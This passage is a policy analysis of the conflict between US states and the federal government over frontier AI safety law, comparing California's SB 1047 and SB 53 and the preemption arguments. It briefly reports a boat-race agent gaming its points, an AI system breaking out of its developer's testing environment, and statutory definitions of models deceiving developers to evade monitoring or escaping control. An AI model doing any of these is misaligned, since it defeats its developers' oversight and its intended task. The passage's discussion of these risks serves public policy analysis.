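But a Democratic governor with national ambitions may welcome a fight with Trump, in which case a law passed under threat could be weaker evidence of concern about AI than one passed quietly. States may also not have risked much by defying the order, since it could not set aside any state law by itself. And even real resolve in Illinois is no evidence that people in Ohio are worried. Federal opposition therefore makes it more believable that the concern in these states is genuine, though it may also be a reason to doubt that the whole country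 shares it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can combine these considerations. The numbers here are illustrative. An observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that concern about catastrophic AI risk is broad, meaning that people across the country share it, and 0.70 that it is local to a few states. The chance of seeing a state law is 0.8 if concern is broad and 0.5 if it is local, because a few worried states may legislate whatever the others think. The chance of a federal attempt to block the law is 0.3 if concern is broad, since attacking a popular safety law is risky, and 0.6 if it is local. The example also assumes that the two observations are independent given each hypothesis, so once the observer knows how widespread the concern is, the law does not help predict the federal attempt.

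After the law alone, the probability of broad concern rises:

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

After the law and the attempt to block it, the probability is lower than it was at the start:

(0.30 × 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.30 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.072 / 0.282 ≈ 0.26

Now suppose the quarrel is only about jurisdiction, so that the federal attempt is equally likely whether concern is broad or local. The attempt then cancels out of the formula and the estimate stays at 0.41. The same events can therefore leave the observer more or less convinced of American concern, depending on what the federal opposition means. With these numbers, the estimate falls below its starting point only if an attempt is less than five-eighths as likely under broad concern as under local concern.

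Actual attempts to preempt state laws don't all imply the same thing about concern in Washington. The House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have barred state laws targeting the development of AI models for three years. But it would also have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, but would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Negotiators would be unlikely to seek that power if they thought the danger was imaginary. Such a proposal may even be more likely if concern is broad, in which case it would raise the estimate above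 0.41.

The assumption of independence leaves out the argument from resolve, because it means that federal threats have no effect on which states pass laws. Relaxing it makes a real difference. Suppose that threats deter half-hearted states, so that the chance of a law is 0.7 if concern is broad and only 0.3 if it is local. Or suppose that they attract governors who want a fight with Trump, so that the chances are 0.8 and 0.7. The probability of broad concern then comes out as follows:

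| Effect of federal threats on states | Federal attempt likelier if concern is local | Federal attempt equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Deter half-hearted states | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Attract governors who want a fight | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The argument from resolve can thus outweigh the bad news in a federal attempt, but only if the observer thinks threats deter states more than they encourage them. The observer should also not count three state laws as three separate pieces of evidence. If they were independent, they would raise the original 0.30 to 0.64, but the later laws borrowed from California's.

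### State politicians who reach Washington

A skeptical foreign ministry might accept all of this as an interesting fact about American society and still see no use for it. The ministry has to deal with people who can sign agreements and command the armed forces, and a worried state senator can do neither.

The natural reply is that state lawmakers can take this concern to Washington when they win seats in Congress. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is vacating. He wants Congress to take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days, according to Lotz's *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026). He would block recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. He would also limit the computing power used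 for AI research, development and training. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) adds that he supports mandatory testing, audits, a kill switch and a strong federal regulator, and that he opposes broad preemption.

These demands go far beyond SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. Anyone judging Wiener by that law would badly underestimate his worry, because a legislator has to settle for what colleagues will vote for and a governor will sign. Some of his alarm may be recent, though. Hours after his victory, he called a new report by METR, an AI research nonprofit, "very concerning." Many people took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement.

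Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, is a counterexample to Wiener. He lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress to Micah Lasher, as Strauss (2026) reported in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*. Neither result clearly shows what voters think about AI, because Bores lost in a crowded field and Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, Wiener rejects criticism of this money and says the group backed him for getting AI regulation passed before any other American lawmaker did.

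A seat in Congress also brings little power at first. Pho (2026) warns in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that writing the first state AI safety law doesn't guarantee a freshman representative any influence over AI policy. Wiener will be one of 435 representatives, and he says he is only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress can rein in AI. Trump could also veto any bill Wiener got through Congress.

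California's approach could become national policy through a bill that weakens California's law. The June draft would have required developers nationwide to disclose catastrophic risks, which is close to what California already required, while suspending the states' power to legislate on model development. Roll Call reported at the time that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, so the federal version might not be as strict.

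National office can also change what a politician wants. A president, unlike a governor, has to worry about losing a military competition with China. Yoder makes a similar point about rising powers, which may cooperate while they are weak and stop once they are strong enough to do as they like. The comparison is rough, since he is writing about countries, but it is a reason not to assume that a governor who signed an AI safety law would accept limits on American AI as president.

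The reply matters more to a foreign government that is planning years ahead. A government that has to decide this winter whether to trust an American promise gets almost no help from the prospect of a more worried Congress or president. If it is deciding whether to spend several years working out how to verify an AI agreement, or getting to know American legislators, people like Wiener are a good reason to make the effort. Such a government might even help them, as foreign pressure helped the losing factions before Bonn. But Putnam thinks such pressure is more likely to backfire when it comes from an adversary. Britain or Japan could probably encourage American supporters of AI limits in public, whereas praise from Beijing would give their opponents something to use against them.

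## The views that the split is about party or jurisdiction, not danger

In the autumn of 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made two different arguments against state AI laws. One was that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was spreading fear to get laws that would hurt its competitors. On a podcast he co-hosts, he also argued that California's SB 53 wasn't bad by itself but that startups would struggle to comply with fifty sets of reporting rules, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication.

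The first argument is about the motives behind the laws, and the second is about who should write them. Each is part of a wider view that many others hold. If either view is right, a foreign government can learn little about American fear of AI from the fight between the states and the White House.

### Party rivalry, ambition and interest

People who hold the first view point to what the laws' backers stood to gain. A Democratic governor may want a public fight with Trump, an advocacy group needs victories to show its donors, and a company may like rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it. But to show that the laws are no evidence of what the backers believe, people who hold this view must also show that the backers would have been just as likely to act if they had thought the danger imaginary.

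Advocacy groups did much of the work on these bills. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was also partly the result of ordinary bargaining. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, describes how a progressive nonprofit's plan for a public computing cluster ended up in the same bill as the safety rules after "some kind of deal". A legislator who voted for that bill may have cared mostly about the cluster.

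Sacks thought party politics was also a factor. He said that Democratic states were encouraging "woke AI", while Republican states were proposing lighter regulation. But his main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with mass casualties. He also said that everyone in the states seemed motivated by "the imperative to do something on AI", which doesn't sound much like a partisan plan. Not all Republicans want to stop the states, either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

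### Sacks and Anthropic

The quarrel with Anthropic began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Clark (2025), one of the company's founders. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish what they know about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want.

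The next day, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when companies get regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and these rules eliminate startups and open-source models.

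Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks then made the partisan charge that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

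Anthropic's chief executive replied a week after the first post. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made three points about state laws:

- Anthropic would prefer a single national standard and had proposed one. It backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.
- SB 53 makes only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had suggested an early version of this exemption, and startups are among its most important customers.
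- Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative".

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups. Compliance tends to favor big companies because much of its cost is fixed. If a safety report cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20 percent for one with $10 million. SB 53 spares the smaller company that cost. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year at the time, so it had asked for a rule that would apply to it but not to its small competitors.

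A subtler version of the charge is still plausible. Anthropic was already publishing safety protocols, so a law that made its large rivals do the same could raise their costs more than its own. But the advantage seems small in practice. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

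The two sides had the same argument again in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues, and that models would wait in line for approval while China raced ahead. This is a serious objection to licensing but a much weaker one to SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for a state official's permission.

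Even if Anthropic does profit from regulation, its stated concern may be real. The economist Bruce Yandle made a related point in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits were no reason to doubt that the Baptists' moral objection was sincere. One company can also have both motives. Clark recalls that in December 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race. It went in circles instead, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem". They were therefore worried about AI doing the wrong thing years before Anthropic existed or any state had a frontier law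 it could profit from.

Anthropic also took a risk by quarreling with the White House, since AI companies depend on the administration for contracts and influence. Taking that risk is some evidence of sincerity, though Amodei was careful to mention everything he agreed with the administration about, including a $200 million defense contract.

None of this settles what California's legislators believed. The ambition theory doesn't rule out public concern about AI, because a politician who backs an AI law to win votes must think that voters want one. But voters may want one for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote after the November 2026 midterms that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. More than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers passed in those elections. A voter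 who doesn't want a data center next door may never have thought about AI and biological weapons, so the general popularity of AI regulation is poor evidence that voters fear catastrophe.

### One rule for the whole country

People who hold the jurisdiction view think the federal government and the states broadly agree about the danger. They argue that companies build frontier models in one state and sell them in all fifty, that only the federal government has the expertise and classified information to judge the worst risks, and that fifty sets of rules would be costly without making anyone safer. Someone who accepts these arguments could be very afraid of AI and still want Congress to preempt SB 53.

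Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bills, is the clearest example. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many of the state efforts "reflect serious work", but that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" and protections shouldn't depend on someone's zip code. Their draft would have let state attorneys general receive safety reports and help enforce the national rules.

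In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on frontier models with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

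Earlier in 2026, Obernolte wanted each agency to regulate AI in its own field, because a model that is too risky for a pacemaker may be harmless in a video game (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward*). That approach assumes the risk depends on how people use a model, and it fits badly with a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon. By July his emphasis had changed, and he was sponsoring rules for the most capable models themselves.

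Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, changed her emphasis even faster. In June she warned mainly about falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later, just after an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, she said that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Both politicians wanted a national standard before and after their emphasis changed. This suggests that, at least for these two, views on the danger are separate from views on jurisdiction.

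OpenAI's case is less clear. In March 2025 it proposed exempting companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models from state rules on frontier model security. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the incentive was "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". By September 2026 the company wanted mandatory national rules and was urging states to act until Congress did. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, citing a jump in AI capabilities. Two months earlier, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had argued that states shouldn't manage "significant national security risks" and had warned against "virtue signaling". So he, like Sacks, combined a claim about jurisdiction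 with one about motives.

Some people who hold this view make a constitutional argument. Lawfare quotes Obernolte calling AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that interfere with trade between states even if Congress has passed nothing. The Supreme Court's decision to let California's pork law stand makes this harder to argue. a16z invests in AI companies, so if self-interest discredited the state laws, it would discredit much of the case against them too. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a constitutional case to a House committee in September 2025, at a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication". The title makes it hard to believe that party rivalry played no part.

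There is also a good safety argument for federal rules. The Illinois law requires audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to write detailed rules could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. He doubts that a state government has the capacity to run such a system for technology companies based elsewhere.

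### Blocking the states without a replacement

The first serious attempts to block state laws included no federal rules to replace them, which is a problem for the jurisdiction view. Bullock writes that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", and that the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI while it pushed for preemption. Two sides that disagree only about who should regulate AI presumably both care about its dangers. But when one side tries to block state laws without offering federal rules, its argument about jurisdiction starts to look like an excuse.

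Obernolte defends the moratorium as a "messaging amendment". He says that its supporters never expected it to get out of committee, that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, and that they only meant that the federal government should "go first and define where the lanes are". This may well be true of him, since he later wrote the rules that the moratorium lacked. It is less convincing for the administration, because Trump may have wanted a single standard that also required very little. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes his demand for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and his executive order a month later, which called for a "minimally burdensome" one.

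Blocking state laws without a federal substitute doesn't prove indifference to danger either. Someone who thinks that losing to China is the real catastrophe could sincerely believe that state rules are worse than no rules. But this person disagrees with California about what the danger is, not only about who has jurisdiction. Bullock thinks AI could have extremely serious national security implications within ten years and possibly within two. It would be odd for someone who shares that fear to accept a ten-year ban on state action with no federal rules in its place.

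A fairer test is whether a federal bill replaces the state rules it removes. Bullock would accept "one-to-one preemption", in which federal rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting displace only the state laws on the same subjects. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). A safety advocate quoted by Roll Call said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". All three could accept a national rule, so they disagree with the White House mainly about what that rule should contain.

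### What the four views predict

The four views can all be partly true. A governor may be both ambitious and frightened, and a congressman may want a national standard partly because his donors do. But the views lead to different expectations. The best way to tell the jurisdiction view from the others is to check whether there is a federal substitute for the state laws. For the party-and-interest view, it is more useful to check whether federal officials target similar laws in both Republican and Democratic states.

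The change of party control in January 2027 will only partly test these views. Democrats are preparing many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The morning after the election, Hashim counted at most 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats for them. They would need 67 and 290 to override a veto on a party-line vote in full chambers, and 60 senators to pass most bills. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce light-touch rules. Any law that passes before 2029 will therefore probably be a compromise. Observers may learn more from the bills Democrats introduce and from whether they still defend the states once they can write national rules themselves.

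| | Only the national government speaks | States show a concern Washington doesn't voice | Party and interest | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the state laws | No particular content; the laws are not evidence of national policy | Duties aimed at mass-casualty harms, even at a cost to local companies | Symbolic duties, favors to allies and terms that suit the companies backing the bill | Duties much like those in federal proposals |
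| Targets of federal action | State laws that get in the way of national policy | Catastrophic-risk laws as well as other AI laws | Laws of Democratic states, while similar Republican ones escape | Laws that conflict or reach across state lines, whichever party passed them |
| Federal substitute | Present only if the national government is itself concerned | Absent or weak | Absent, or written to suit the party in power and its allies | Present, and about as strong as what it displaces |
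| Support across party lines | Matters in Congress, not in the states | Members of both parties support safety duties in the states | Votes follow party lines | Members of both parties support safety duties but disagree about preemption |
| After a change of party control | National conduct changes with the national government, whatever the states do | States keep their laws, and their politicians press for similar ones in Washington | The parties swap positions on states' rights | The argument over who regulates continues, and both sides still accept that the danger is real |

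## What California dropped and kept between SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills against catastrophes involving frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both describe much the same disasters, but SB 53 asks far less of developers, so the difference between them is a rough measure of what California was willing to impose on its own companies. The state had a lot to lose by getting this wrong, as it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by Newsom's count in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

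### SB 1047's duties and penalties

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Without the cost test, the bill might one day have covered small companies, because computing gets cheaper and a run of 10^26 operations might fall to a few million dollars. The bill also applied to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, if a developer started with a covered model, spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

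The bill's term for a catastrophe was "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
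- Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 gave no number for mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible if a model repeated a published textbook. Legislators were evidently already thinking in 2024 about AI systems that do damage on their own, as well as terrorists who use them.

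Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request.

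Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it, even internally.

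"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful person would have done in the same position. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could do well on all four and still lose. The bill was therefore hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, and nobody could tell a company in advance exactly how much safety was enough.

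The bill backed these duties with several checks. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor and have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance every year. They would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the updated thresholds.

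The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could add a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

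The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows at least two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, among the Assembly's yes votes. Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for that but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature never overrode the veto.

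### Newsom's objection to the method

In his veto message, Newsom mostly objected to how SB 1047 determined which models to regulate. He thought that thresholds based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone relied on it for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which he thought the bill lacked.

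In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the state had to act before "a major catastrophe" happened. He rejected the opinion that "there's no problem here to solve" and called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

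But Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, so it doesn't explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It spares smaller developers most of its duties, although he had warned that smaller models might be as dangerous, and it applies whether people use a model in a hospital or a video game.

One can reconcile the two decisions, because a crude threshold does less harm if crossing it means publishing documents than if it could mean a lawsuit for hundreds of millions of dollars. But if that was his reasoning, Newsom's real concern in 2024 was how burdensome the duties were, which he mentioned only in passing when he wrote of "stringent standards" and the danger of curtailing innovation.

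### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed their "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and the state develops ways to check. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

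The Senate first passed a version of SB 53 in May 2025. Assembly amendments later added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part that regulates developers, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The Assembly passed the amended bill with 59 yes votes, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez among the yes votes. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. So a few Republicans supported each bill in the Assembly, but the Senate votes roughly matched the party balance there, and both of SB 53's sponsors were Democrats.

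GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the law as Newsom signed it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, and the law sets no minimum training cost. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

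The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- Giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
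- Carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

Compared with SB 1047, this definition sets a numerical threshold for casualties, doubles the one for damage, and lists escape from human control as a separate danger. The legislature's findings also list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. California therefore wrote one of the more contested fears about AI into law while dropping most of SB 1047's strict duties.

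A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds to the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures the model weights. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

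Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. This is SB 53's requirement that most resembles a safety duty, but the developer chooses what to promise. A demanding framework carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer can also weaken its promises later if it discloses the change and gives a reason.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

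Many serious risks may arise before a model is released, because companies first use their best models internally, including for AI research. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule".

Every frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

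- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

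Under this definition, a developer would not have to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights of the world's most capable model, as long as nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a theft of weights demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Other governments will see little of what California learns from incident reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents.

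SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting such dangers anonymously.

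SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who trains the models and discovers something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks.

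SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only large developers can incur it. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year when the law was new, took in that much about every 75 minutes. The fine falls short of the "severe consequences" Newsom had asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

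### A federal rule in place of the state's

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that chooses the federal standard tells the office, and the state then treats compliance with it as compliance with the state rules. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

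Because guidance documents qualify, even a voluntary federal standard could take the place of California's incident-reporting rules. A developer that chose such a standard would violate California law by failing to meet it, even though the federal government had left it optional. This arrangement applies only to incident reports. No federal rule can replace the published frameworks in this way, although SB 53 does give way to federal law wherever Congress preempts it.

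Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, went further than SB 53's text. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California should align its rules with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked the legislature to watch for such standards and to align with them "while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". He also described the law as a way to press the federal government to act.

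This is good evidence that part of the quarrel is about jurisdiction. Newsom was willing to accept a national rule as long as it was no weaker than California's. SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, which shows that the state's legislators see the appeal of a single rule too.

SB 53 defers to the federal government in other ways too. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law would therefore not cover the risk of the armed forces lawfully using a frontier model to kill more than 50 people.

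| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and of some expensive fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties (no number), or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
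| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no use or release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year | No requirement; the framework describes how the company uses third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; most kinds of incident require actual harm |
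| Internal use | Same ban on unreasonable risk as for release | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent, if there is harm or imminent danger; damages are extra | $1 million per violation |
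| Cloud computing companies | Identify very large customers and be able to cut them off | No requirement |

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", because California's political process had rejected the ban on unsafe release, the mandatory audits and the board. This is a little harsh, because a company must also follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 is also stricter than SB 1047 on a few points. For example, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047's large penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat. But the Stanford analysis is right about the main change, which was to drop the ban on unsafe release, so SB 53 does not forbid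 any models.

### The incident that California did not have to hear about

The best defense of a disclosure law is that governments don't yet know enough to write anything better. In their Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see the evidence that SB 53 generates as a way to ease it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

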